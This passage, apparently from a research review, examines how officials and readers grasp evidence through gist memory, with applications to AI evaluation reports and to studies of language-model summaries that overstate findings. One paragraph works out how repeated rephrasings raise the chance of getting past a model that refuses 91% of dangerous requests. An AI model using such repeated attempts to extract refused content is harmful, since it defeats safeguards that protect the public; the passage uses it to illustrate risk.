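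Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. With the calculator, an official could set a maximum cost per person helped and apply it to every programme, which would give an elasticity of 1. The actual figure was 0.53. Some of the gap may reflect what officials want, since launching a programme can help a career whatever its size, and some may reflect their reliance on gist.

The side-by-side results look more like gist reasoning. Officials clearly recognised which of the two programmes had more impact, but they distinguished much less between weaker versions with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the best version's impact. An ordinal gist would produce this pattern, because "this one does less" is equally true of all three. Difficult arithmetic is a less convincing explanation here, because the two programmes on screen differed in only one of the three facts.

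The officials also responded more to how long effects lasted (an elasticity of 0.58) than to the number of people reached (0.24), while the public showed the opposite pattern (0.26 for duration and 0.32 for people reached). Multiplying by years is no easier than multiplying by people, so the officials' pattern might come from what the numbers meant to them. "It wears off in days" is a clearly bad gist, while 10,000 people and 1 million people are both "a lot". The public's responses don't fit this explanation, so the results support it weakly at best.

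The evidence therefore better supports difficulty as an explanation for much of the weak response, and ordinal gist plausibly explains part of the rest. Toma and Bell didn't ask officials what each programme meant to them, which would have helped to separate the two. Only 13% of the officials they invited took part, and many were recruited through their agencies' evidence specialists, so other officials may respond even less to impact. But Markus Goldstein points out in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* that the experiment captures first impressions. Officials usually have longer to think about a real budget.

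### Which facts officials use

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), who work with Harvard's People Lab, tested which parts of the evidence about a programme influence local officials. They showed 1,713 US local government employees tables comparing two hypothetical programmes, such as two ways of reducing evictions. Each table covered 15 features of the evidence, with randomly varied content, and participants chose which programme, if either, to recommend.

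| Difference in the evidence | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Lower cost instead of higher | +5.7 |
| Can use existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 people studied instead of 20 | +3.2 |
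| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (not significant) |

Participants gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. Part of the reason seems to be a halo effect, in which one good quality makes others look better. Participants rated the evidence for a programme as more trustworthy when the reported effect was large, even though the method was the same. If readers of AI evaluation reports react this way, a model's big lead on a benchmark will make the benchmark look more reliable to them.

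The halo effect fits fuzzy-trace theory, because a reader who has taken away the gist "this programme works" might judge the details by it. But the effect could occur even if the theory were wrong that people store wording and meaning separately. Many participants may also not have known why a randomised experiment is better evidence. Those with more research experience paid somewhat more attention to the method, though almost all such differences between groups were too uncertain to rely on.

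The wording of results also affected participants' recommendations. In the eviction scenario, the city's eviction rate was 6%, and a report could describe a large effect as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, 0.5 standard deviations or 25%. Across the scenarios, participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the percentage change than when they read either of the other two descriptions. The percentage change may have had a clearer meaning. Participants could also have been responding to the larger number, which would be a more literal way of reading than the theory expects of adults.

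These results come from an unusual sample. The researchers emailed 227,721 people, and 0.7% responded. Only 2.5% of the participants were elected officials, 39% were frontline workers or other staff, and 39% were lower-level managers.

Brazilian mayors paid more attention to sample size. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the chance to buy the results of a study on early childhood programmes. The officials paid with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, giving up tickets worth about $36 on average. They offered more for studies with larger samples, and changed their beliefs more after seeing results from a large study. Whether the study took place in the United States or in a developing country made no clear difference to how much they offered or how much they changed their beliefs.

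The small effect of location is surprising, since a mayor might easily think "that's a rich country, so it won't work here". Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't predict whether a mayor will form that gist, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the theory. The preference for larger samples could come from an ordinal gist such as "bigger studies are better", but 59% of those who said they preferred large studies gave statistical precision as a reason. Hjort and colleagues also calculated that the mayors responded to sample size less than a statistically ideal reader would. This calculation is only suggestive because they didn't measure how certain the mayors were to begin with.

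The fuzzy-processing preference is one explanation for why sample size mattered more in Brazil. The US employees could tell two programmes apart by their effects and had little need for finer detail. The mayors had to bid before they saw any result, knowing only a study's location and sample size. However, anyone would give a fact more attention when it is one of two than when it is one of 15, and the two groups were also making different decisions.

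In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% were using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. The experiment can't show whether mayors acted on the simple conclusion that the letters work or on a detailed understanding of the findings, because either would have been enough.

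### Framing among elected politicians

Elected politicians are about as susceptible to framing as citizens are. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The paper's supporting materials contain the figures for 154 of these politicians and 1,557 citizens. The politicians chose the gamble 41% of the time in the gain frame and 80% in the loss frame, compared with 36% and 71% for citizens. The framing effect was 39 percentage points for politicians and 35 for citizens, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with the accountants, there is no clear sign that experience increases the framing effect.

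Another of their experiments tested whether the size of a loss affects support for further spending. In the scenario, a government had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and had lost either $50 million or $200 million of it. The department in charge requested another $100 million and expected to recover both that sum and all of the earlier loss. Among 382 politicians, 86% supported the request after the smaller loss and 81% after the larger one, which was not a significant difference.

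The experiment can't show whether these politicians ignored the amounts and decided on the gist "we've lost some money and could get it back", or weighed the amounts against the department's record. A politician who believed the department's forecast would have been keener to invest the $100 million after the larger loss, because the forecast profit was then $200 million instead of $50 million. But a department that has lost $200 million is also less believable, and that doubt could have cancelled out the appeal of the larger forecast.

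Later studies have found that politicians' responses to risk also depend on their circumstances. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found a framing effect among 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding them that they were accountable to the public made them take more risks, but only if they planned to seek re-election. Weinberg (2023), in *Feelings of trust, distrust and risky decision-making in political office*, studied over 100 national politicians in the UK, Canada and South Africa and found preliminary evidence that the effect of gains and losses depends on how much politicians feel the public trusts or distrusts them. Fuzzy-trace theory's formal model could represent these differences as a changed taste for risk, but the theory does not predict them.

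The standard disease problem also can't show why politicians are susceptible to framing, because the rival theories predict the same switch. Telling the theories apart requires altered descriptions like those DeKay used.

### Probabilities in words and numbers

Intelligence analysts often avoid numerical probabilities because they worry that a figure like 65 percent will look more scientific than it is and encourage decision-makers to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers around the rank of colonel. The officials read about proposed actions, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given either in words ("likely") or in numbers ("65 percent"). They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting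 for more information.

Officials were no more willing to act when they read numbers instead of words. In a group of 199 officials who read only about a hostage rescue, numbers lowered average support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised average support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. A separate group of 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. Across all of these, numbers reduced support for acting by only 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = 0.49), but the reduction was 0.92 points in the neutral version of the hostage rescue, which the first group had also read. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is therefore fairly good for that scenario and weak for the others. Numbers made members of the public more cautious in most versions.

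Fuzzy-trace theory can explain this as a difference in the gist people take from each format. "Likely" suggests "it should work", while 65% makes the 35% chance of failure obvious. But the officials may have taken "likely" to mean a probability well above 65%. In that case, they would have been responding sensibly to a higher estimate, and no theory of gist would be needed to explain their response.

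Decision-makers sometimes have to estimate probabilities themselves, for example when a report gives only a verdict, and they tend to be far too certain. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 security officials from more than 40 countries. Most were estimates of the chance that a factual statement was true. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. The officials were similarly overconfident whether they answered in words or numbers. About 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

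Yet the officials were good at judging which statements were more likely to be true than others, and much better at this than at making numerical estimates. One would expect this of people who think in ordinal gists, but overconfidence has many possible causes. The officials' overconfidence was also partly correctable. Those who spent about two minutes reading how overconfident their predecessors had been made significantly more accurate estimates.

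### Motivated reasoning

People sometimes interpret evidence in ways that support a conclusion they already want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. It can explain many misreadings of an evaluation report without referring to gist. If a model scores just under the threshold for stronger safeguards, an executive who wants to release it can read the result as "below the line", and a regulator who wants to intervene can read it as "almost there".

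Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that both readers will simplify the score, while motivated reasoning predicts the direction in which each will be biased. Both could easily happen at once, if a reader settles on whichever of several available gists fits what they want to believe. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what readers believed or wanted before they saw the evidence.

Hjort and colleagues recorded the mayors' beliefs in advance. On average, the mayors neither interpreted results as confirming what they already thought nor accepted good news about a programme more readily than bad news, as they might have if they were reasoning from their wishes. However, about a quarter of participants didn't change their beliefs at all. The estimates were imprecise, and mayors may have had little reason to resist findings about early childhood programmes. The results could be quite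 different on more partisan subjects. Christensen and Moynihan, whom Spohn and colleagues cite, found that politicians were more resistant than the general public to attempts to correct motivated reasoning.

A reader's wishes may also affect which evidence they ask for next. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, told policymakers that a large trial had found a widely used policy ineffective. The policymakers, who had been too optimistic about the policy, revised their views but became less interested in running experiments. An executive who reacted the same way would accept a bad safety result and then commission fewer tests.

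Motivated reasoning could be a bigger problem in companies, where an executive's pay may depend on a release. None of these experiments tested company executives or boards, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation. The accountants Reyna studied are the closest comparison, but they had nothing to gain from either answer.

### Which findings support fuzzy-trace theory

None of these findings fits only fuzzy-trace theory. The side-by-side comparison comes closest, since officials saw which programme did more but gave much less weight to how much more. Toma and Bell's account would also explain this result if officials had found it easy to rank the programmes but hard to put a value on the difference. The framing effects, the halo effect and the weak response to impact each have at least one other explanation that works as well or better.

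Several results count against the strict categorical rule. Every programme in Toma and Bell's experiment helped some people, so officials who used only that category would have had an elasticity of zero. In Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's hostage scenario, the estimated chance that the hostages were at the suspected location was 50%, 65% or 80%. All three estimates fall in the same category, because the hostages might or might not be there, yet officials generally supported the optimistic plans and opposed the pessimistic ones. The People Lab's participants responded differently to "25% lower" and "1.5 percentage points lower", although both put a programme in the category "it works".

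The voting model fits these results better because it uses exact quantities as well as categories. But it was designed for choices between two options and would need a new rule to predict how much an official will pay for one programme. If researchers could also choose the weight of each level freely after seeing the data, the model could fit almost any elasticity between 0 and 1, so the officials' elasticity of 0.33 would be weak evidence for it.

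## What remains after delay, briefings and summaries

The officials in most of these experiments could look at the numbers while they answered. But a minister may decide two weeks after hearing about a finding, and may have read only someone else's summary of it. In that case, fuzzy-trace theory's claims about memory matter as much as its claims about choice.

### Two memories that fade at different speeds

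According to the theory, verbatim memory fades quickly, while memory for gist lasts longer. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives the example of someone who learns that a farmer has 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. The person can repeat those numbers for a short time, but remembers for longer that the farmer has more cows than dogs. The theory predicts that an official will likewise forget that a model scored 0.81 before forgetting that the score was above the threshold.

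People store gist and wording separately, so they can retrieve the gist without the wording and may then remember things that never happened. The standard demonstration is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott experiment. Participants study a list of 12 to 15 related words, such as "note", "sound", "piano", "sing", "radio" and "band", that leaves out the obvious word, "music". Later, they say which words in a new set were on the list. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites an 81% rate of wrongly accepting the missing word, close to the acceptance rate for words that were on the list. Participants were also as likely to say they remembered the missing word appearing as they were for listed words.

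Fuzzy-trace theorists call this phantom recollection. "Music" fits the gist of the list so well that it feels like one of the words. In the opposite process, recollection rejection, someone remembers the actual words clearly enough to tell that "music" wasn't one of them. *Context and target recollection for words and pictures in young adults* attributes this process to verbatim memory. One alternative explanation for the false memories is that reading "piano" and "band" brings "music" to mind, and people later mistake their own thought for a word they saw.

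Researchers estimate the two kinds of memory from people's answers, using a method called conjoint recognition. In a simplified version by Stahl and Klauer, participants sort test words into three groups: words from the list, new words related to the list and unrelated new words. The chance that someone wrongly places a related new word on the list is

P = (1 − V) × (G + (1 − G) × b) × a

Here V is the chance that verbatim memory of the real list shows the person that the word is new. G is the chance that, if it doesn't, the person retrieves the gist and sees that the word is related. *b* is the chance of guessing that a word is related, and *a* is the chance of then guessing that it was on the list.

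Suppose that soon after someone studies the list, V is 0.6 and G is 0.9, with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.1. The chance of a false memory is about 18%. A week later, V has fallen to 0.1 but G only to 0.8, and the chance has risen to 37%. Both memories are weaker, but the error is twice as common because the verbatim memory that would have corrected it is nearly gone.

Obidziński and Nieznański (2017), in *False memory for orthographically versus semantically similar words in adolescents with dyslexia*, used the simplified model to compare 33 high school students with dyslexia and 38 without. For words with similar meanings, the students with dyslexia had lower estimates of verbatim memory but higher estimates of gist memory. That would be hard to explain if people had only one kind of memory and differed only in how good it was. But the model assumes two kinds of memory, so it will produce an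 estimate of each whether or not both exist. The simplified version is also less established than the original. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, set out to test it because they were unsure which memory processes it measures.

### Patients who remembered inferences as statements

Reyna's group used recognition models to study memory for official safety information about the drugs hydroxychloroquine and methotrexate, which is closer to an evaluation report. They compared young adults with older patients, who had more knowledge and experience of medication. The young adults generally had stronger verbatim memory, and the older patients had stronger memory for gist. The patients were better at telling true statements about the drugs from false ones, but worse at telling which statements had been in the text. They also believed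 that the text had stated things they had only inferred from it. For example, a patient who read that a drug can damage the liver might remember a warning about alcohol that the text didn't contain.

The two groups in this 2020 conference paper differed in both age and knowledge. *A case for characterizing declarative memory commission errors in healthy aging* describes research suggesting that people rely more on gist as they get older, especially after long delays. The patients' weaker verbatim memory may therefore have come from their age, and their stronger gist from their knowledge. If so, a senior official who is new to AI could be worse off than either group, because they would have the patients' weaker memory for wording without the knowledge that made the patients' inferences mostly correct.

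### One finding, three retellings

Consider an invented finding from an evaluation report:

> The model took full control of 60 of 200 simulated company networks (30%, 95% confidence interval 24% to 37%). Nobody was defending the networks, and the testers gave the model one employee's password to start with.

An adviser with the report open writes in a briefing, "In tests, the model took over 30% of simulated company networks, though nobody was defending them." A reporter who sees the briefing writes, "AI can take over nearly a third of company networks, tests show." The minister reads the story and two weeks later tells colleagues, "It can hack into our companies, and the testers warned that we're not ready." The table shows what should survive, according to fuzzy-trace theory.

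| Part of the finding | Briefing | News story | Minister's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can take over company networks | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 30% | Kept | "Nearly a third" | Lost |
| Interval of 24% to 37% | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Nobody was defending the networks | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| The model started with a password | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The testers gave a warning | Not in the report | Not in the story | Added |

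The interval is lost first because both ends mean the same thing to the adviser, that the model can take over some networks. It would be more likely to be remembered if the developer's alert level were 35%, since the gist could then be "it might be over the line". The detail that there were no defenders lasts longer because it changes the meaning to "it works when nobody is on guard". The password matters just as much, but an adviser who doesn't know how hard it is to get a first foothold in a network may take it for a technicality. Nobody gave a warning, but the adviser remembers one because it fits the gist that the model is dangerous, which is the same kind of false memory as "music".

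Much of this would happen even if the theory were wrong. The adviser and the reporter had the text in front of them, so they didn't forget anything. They had little space, and anyone summarizing this finding in one sentence would probably leave out the interval. Only the minister's account depends on how long memories last. Researchers could test that step by giving officials the news story and asking them two weeks later which of several sentences appeared in it. The theory predicts that they will accept "the testers warned that companies are not ready" much more often than an equally plausible sentence that doesn't fit the gist. If they accept both equally often, the theory is wrong about this kind of reading.

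People who hear only a retelling also cannot use the original wording to correct an error. Recollection rejection requires some memory of that wording, and the minister never saw the sentence about the missing defenders. Similarly, the Department of Energy's doubts had not reached some readers of the intelligence on Iraq's aluminium tubes.

### What reporters keep and readers pass on

Ju and You (2018), in *Developing a gist-extraction typology based on journalistic lead writing*, studied how reporters turn official findings into an opening sentence, or lead. Nine South Korean reporters wrote 246 leads for 164 government press releases about food risks and explained their choices. A former journalist sorted their methods into seven types. In 321 published stories on the same press releases, the most common methods were giving a striking example (77 stories), explaining an unfamiliar term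 by its use or purpose (75), and cutting technical details and names from the release's first paragraph (74).

Another type, found in only 25 stories, was making sense of numbers. In one press release, norovirus had caused 504 cases, or 53%, of winter food poisoning, which became "more than half" in the lead. In another, violations at 197 of 2,127 businesses became "one out of ten". Both roundings are fair. But when a release listed products between a few months and a few years past their expiry date, the lead mentioned a tea more than three years past it. A reporter who treated the interval in the invented finding this way would write that the model can take over "up to 37%" of networks.

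The reporters fit 92% of the leads into one of the seven types. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the types came from those same leads. Ju and You also didn't measure what readers understood or remembered. The study is more useful as a record of how reporters use numbers than as a test of fuzzy-trace theory.

To study how readers pass stories on, Broniatowski and two colleagues counted Facebook shares of news articles about vaccines that appeared during the 2014–2015 measles outbreak linked to Disneyland. Articles with a clear gist and articles with statistical detail were both more likely to be shared at least once, but only a clear gist predicted further shares. This fits the idea that detail helps convince the first reader, but readers pass on the meaning. However, the researchers didn't assign the gists at random, so the articles may have differed in other ways that affected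 sharing, such as how strongly they took a side. People can also share an article without believing or even reading it.

METR staff expected something similar to happen to their own work. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2026 that they thought people would strip the caveats from their graph of time horizons, the task lengths at which AI systems succeed half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". The caveats were easy to find in the researcher's list of corrections, which METR (2026) had published in January. They included that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

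The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that by April, optimists were using the graph to claim that human-level AI was close, people worried about safety were using it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and chief executives were changing strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The graph measures none of these things. The staff's expectation seems to have been right, but nobody recorded which of these readers had seen the caveats. Some may have forgotten them, some may have ignored them because they liked the conclusion, and others may have seen only the graph on social media.

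### Summaries written by AI

An adviser who has an hour to read a 200-page system card may ask an AI model to summarise it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, the latest from early 2025, with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, described past results in the present tense, or recommended an action.

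On medical abstracts, three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. One abstract concluded that two doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, much as the theory would predict for a human reader's memory. But a model can produce a broad summary without anything like gist memory, so the resemblance is not evidence for the theory.

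Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary. Claude models were an exception, and didn't generalise significantly more than the original abstracts.

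The measure counts even very mild changes, such as a shift from "coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats to "coffee does not increase" them, which few readers would notice. The percentages therefore include many summaries that wouldn't mislead a minister. The comparison with experts is also demanding, because a press office or a hurried adviser might exaggerate more.

Newer models still overstate evidence, although the best 2026 test gave them a harder task. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven AI systems write research reports from many sources. Another AI model rated how well each main claim matched the evidence in the documents the report cited. On each of four question sets, at least 22% of every system's claims were materially overstated. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85% to 93%.

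GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. The researchers then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of materially overstated claims.

| Model and sources | No extra instructions | Told to match the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, web search | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, full documents | 23% | 12% |
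| Claude Sonnet 5, web search | 61% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, full documents | 51% | 25% |

Here instructions helped, and most when the model also had the full text. The earlier backfire involved different instructions, models and tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other. The exact percentages call for some caution, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the AI judge's findings that a claim was materially overstated. Even so, an adviser who wants a summary of a system card would do better to give the model the whole card than to let it search for the card.

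One possible reason for the overstatement is that models rate broad claims higher than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), AI models rated broad scientific statements higher than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while the human participants clearly didn't.

How a model interprets a document can also depend on which part it reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study tested one model on a small set of journals, and no published test appears to have used AI evaluation reports. But the same problem could easily arise with a system card. For example, a model that read only the executive summary of Anthropic's September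 card would miss the more cautious wording on CB-1 in the detailed findings.

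## Trials in which readers were told what the numbers mean

If readers remember the meaning of a finding for longer than its wording, an evaluator could state the meaning in the report instead of leaving readers to work it out. Several research teams have tested this idea in randomised trials. Most of the trials used health information, but one used the output of an automated detection tool, which makes it the closest so far to a test of AI evaluation reports.

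### Spotting coordinated misinformation

Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, tested 205 online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants used Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how a web link spreads on social media. It is meant to help people judge whether a link belongs to a coordinated misinformation campaign, in which a few accounts make misleading content look popular. Each participant judged one of three links, all to articles containing misinformation about COVID-19, so the question was how the link had spread, not whether the article was true.

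The tool's breakout score is the number of other platforms a link has spread to. Two more figures show whether a few accounts do most of the sharing.

| Link | Breakout score | Average tweets per user | Tweets from the most active 10% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely coordinated | 2 | 1.11 | 19.5% |
| Possibly coordinated | 3 | 1.08 | 16.8% |
| Not coordinated | 1 | 1.00 | 11.1% |

All participants read a tutorial on how the tool calculates these figures. It defined the breakout score as the "number of other social media platforms with links pointing to the original post" and explained that a platform counts once the link has had more than 100 interactions there. It didn't explain what a high score might mean. A randomly chosen group then read another section, "The Bottom Line", which said that "A high score might indicate a coordinated misinformation campaign", because an article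 on more platforms can reach and manipulate more people. It added that most links score 1 or lower.

On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated how much they agreed that their link was coordinated. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Link | Calculation tutorial only | With "The Bottom Line" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely coordinated | 0.16 | 0.60 | +0.44 |
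| Possibly coordinated | 0.01 | 0.44 | +0.43 |
| Not coordinated | −0.86 | −1.43 | −0.57 |

The extra section raised ratings of the two suspicious links and lowered ratings of the uncoordinated one. The gap between the definitely coordinated link and the uncoordinated one doubled, from about one point to two. The effect of the tutorial thus depended on the link, and this interaction was significant (F(2,199) = 3.74, p = 0.03) but fairly small. It explains about 4% of the variation in ratings left after removing the average effects of the link and the tutorial (partial eta squared = 0.04).

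The two tutorials did not produce significantly different ratings for any single link. The largest difference, for the uncoordinated link, had a p-value of 0.06 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.42 after. So the trial is reasonable evidence that the explanation spread the ratings apart, but it can't show which links people judged better. Each person saw only one link, so the improvement is a difference between six groups of about 34 people, none of whom had to tell two links apart.

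Ratings of the ambiguous link moved towards "coordinated", though not significantly. Gleaves and Broniatowski take the similar ratings of the two suspicious links as a sign that people sort links into "some evidence of coordination" and "none". But the ambiguous link was rated about 0.15 points below the definitely coordinated one after either tutorial, so the explanation didn't bring their ratings closer together. The groups were also small enough that the true gap could be as large as a full point. A more literal explanation is that the ambiguous link had the highest breakout score of the three, and participants had just read that a high score was suspicious.

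### Meaning or more information

The group without "The Bottom Line" had the figures, and the tool showed everyone baseline values for comparison. But that group's tutorial didn't explain whether a high figure suggested coordination or its absence. Almost any theory of reading predicts that people will do better once they know that. The paper's abstract describes the comparison as between a gist and "the same information presented as verbatim quantitative metrics". This seems too generous, because "The Bottom Line" added the direction of each measure, a reason for it and a reminder of what is normal.

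Some of the evidence suggests that the explanation worked by conveying what the numbers meant, not just by making people read them more carefully. Participants also had to report the exact figures, and the interaction remained when the researchers controlled for whether they reported them correctly (p = 0.02).

In fuzzy-trace theory, a gist depends on background knowledge, so giving one to a novice usually involves teaching something, and a bare label such as "high" is not enough. Added information is therefore not a flaw in the design, provided it helps the reader interpret the figure. The point about reaching more people to manipulate explains why the breakout score matters, whereas the rule about 100 interactions only makes the score more exact.

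The harder problem is that the trial can't separate understanding from following instructions. Nobody knew for certain who had organised the spread of each link, so the "correct" rating was the one that agreed with the tool's own measures. Readers could more or less learn from "The Bottom Line" how the researchers would mark their answers. A third group could have read only a rule, such as "treat any score above 1 as suspicious", without the reason for it. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, people who know the reason should do better than this group on cases where the rule fails, such as an article about an earthquake that reaches every platform because many people want to read it. If the two groups did equally well on such cases, knowing the reason would not have helped.

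Evaluability theory offers a rival explanation. It holds that people find an unfamiliar number easier to judge and use when added words, figures or images put it in context, according to *“R” you getting this?*, a study of how the public understands infection statistics. The theory predicts the same result without assuming separate memories for wording and meaning, and this trial provides no evidence for one theory over the other.

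The explanation did not significantly improve participants' ratings of how well they could make sense of the tool's output (p = 0.11). People who gave higher ratings distinguished the links better, but the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data. They also couldn't measure how long anyone spent reading, so some of the benefit may have come from extra reading time.

### A leaflet added to a booklet

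England's bowel cancer screening programme posts a test kit to people's homes, usually without any contact with a doctor, so people have to decide from written information. In *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening*, Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2013) tried to make this information easier to understand. They put a verbal label beside each important number, as in "most people [98 out of 100]", and cut whatever they considered non-essential.

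The team then tested the leaflet on 28 people in three rounds, revising it until at least 80% of readers in a round answered each question correctly. The most persistent misunderstanding was that an abnormal result always means cancer. After the first round, the team added a sentence stating that it doesn't, but too many readers still got the question wrong. The leaflet passed after the team simplified the layout and added that for most people the follow-up test will show no cancer. The new sentence may not explain the improvement, because there were so few readers and the team made several changes at once. But it does tell readers what will probably happen to them, which the earlier sentence did not.

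*The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* (Smith, Raine and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial of a short leaflet. The researchers wrote to 4,452 people aged 45 to 59, who were below screening age, at three general practices in deprived areas and one in an affluent area. Everyone received the standard 16-page booklet, and half also received the leaflet. Only 964 people (22%) returned a usable questionnaire.

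| Outcome | Booklet only | Booklet and leaflet | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge (at least 5 of 9 correct) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 0.009 |
| Average knowledge score out of 9 | 7.59 | 7.81 | 0.057 |
| Would definitely do the test | 73.8% | 75.7% | 0.50 |

The leaflet probably improved knowledge a little, but the researchers acknowledge that five correct answers to nine true-or-false questions is a low threshold. The largest gain was on a simple fact, that people aged 60 to 74 are sent the kit (86.7% against 79.0%). The groups scored almost the same (68.5% and 68.4%) on whether the test can miss cancer, which matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on it. The improvement seems to come more from reading some facts twice than from understanding the gist better.

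The lack of effect on intention isn't necessarily a failure, because the leaflet was meant to inform people without persuading them, and nearly 98% of respondents already said they would definitely or probably do the test. Smith and colleagues expected people with low numeracy to benefit most, but found no sign of that.

The leaflet may have made people with low numeracy less likely to read the booklet. In this group, 72% of those who received both documents reported reading the booklet, compared with 79% of those who received only the booklet. The difference could be due to chance, but some people could plausibly have read the leaflet's three easy pages and decided that was enough.

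### Teenagers and repeated risks

Reyna and Mills (2014) tested a much longer intervention. A teenager can correctly reason that having unprotected sex once carries a fairly low risk of pregnancy or infection, and decide that the risk is worth taking. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that teenagers will take fewer risks if they think in categories, for example that once can be enough to catch HIV.

*Reducing the Risk Plus (RTR+)* (2016), an evidence summary from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 734 people aged 14 to 19 to an established sex education course, the same course with added gist, or a course on communication skills that didn't cover sex. The gist version took 16 hours. It taught the risk of repeated acts as well as single ones, and helped teenagers recall their own values when making a decision.

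If each act carries a risk *p* and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one bad outcome in *n* acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A hypothetical risk of 5% per act becomes about 95% over 60 acts, so a fair gist changes from "it probably won't happen" to "it's almost bound to happen." Readers can misjudge an AI model's refusal rate in the same way. If a model refuses 91% of dangerous requests, someone who tries 30 versions of a request has about a 94% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. A minister is unlikely to work this out from the 91%.

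Compared with the communication course, the gist-enhanced course improved 17 of the 26 outcomes that Reyna and Mills measured. Any decent sex education could have produced much of that improvement, so the comparison with the standard course is a better test of the added gist. The enhanced course had larger effects than the standard course on nine outcomes. The behavioural results are more impressive. Among teenagers who had not yet had sex, the odds of starting within a year were 84% lower after the enhanced course than after the communication course. Teenagers who took the enhanced course also reported fewer sexual partners at 3, 6 and 12 months. The CDC found no significant effects of the standard course on the outcomes it reviews.

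This trial is the best evidence that teaching gist can change what people do, and the effects lasted for a year. It isn't conclusive, because the teenagers reported their own behaviour and Reyna was testing her own theory. Some of the improvements, such as seeing risk in categorical terms, were also close to what the course taught directly. The enhanced course added several elements at once, so the trial can't show whether the gist of the risk, the arithmetic of repeated acts or the practice in recalling values made the difference.

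### Trials that found no benefit

In *Impact of a decision aid about stratified ovarian cancer risk-management* (2017), Meisel, Freeman and colleagues gave 1,031 women one of two versions of a website about a proposed screening programme based on genetic risk. The "gist" version had five pages and the extended version had eight. Average knowledge of ovarian cancer rose by about one point out of ten in both groups, to 6.79 with the short version and 6.76 with the long one. Intention to take part in the programme was also nearly the same in both groups.

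This is only weak evidence against fuzzy-trace theory. Meisel and colleagues took their hypothesis from cognitive load theory, which holds that extra detail overloads working memory, and "gist" in their trial mainly meant less text. After reading, only 24% of women with the short version and 28% with the long one knew one of the most important points, that an ultrasound scan can't easily find ovarian cancer early. A woman who misses that point could easily expect too much from screening. The result does suggest that the three extra pages added little, though the researchers didn't record how much of either version people read.

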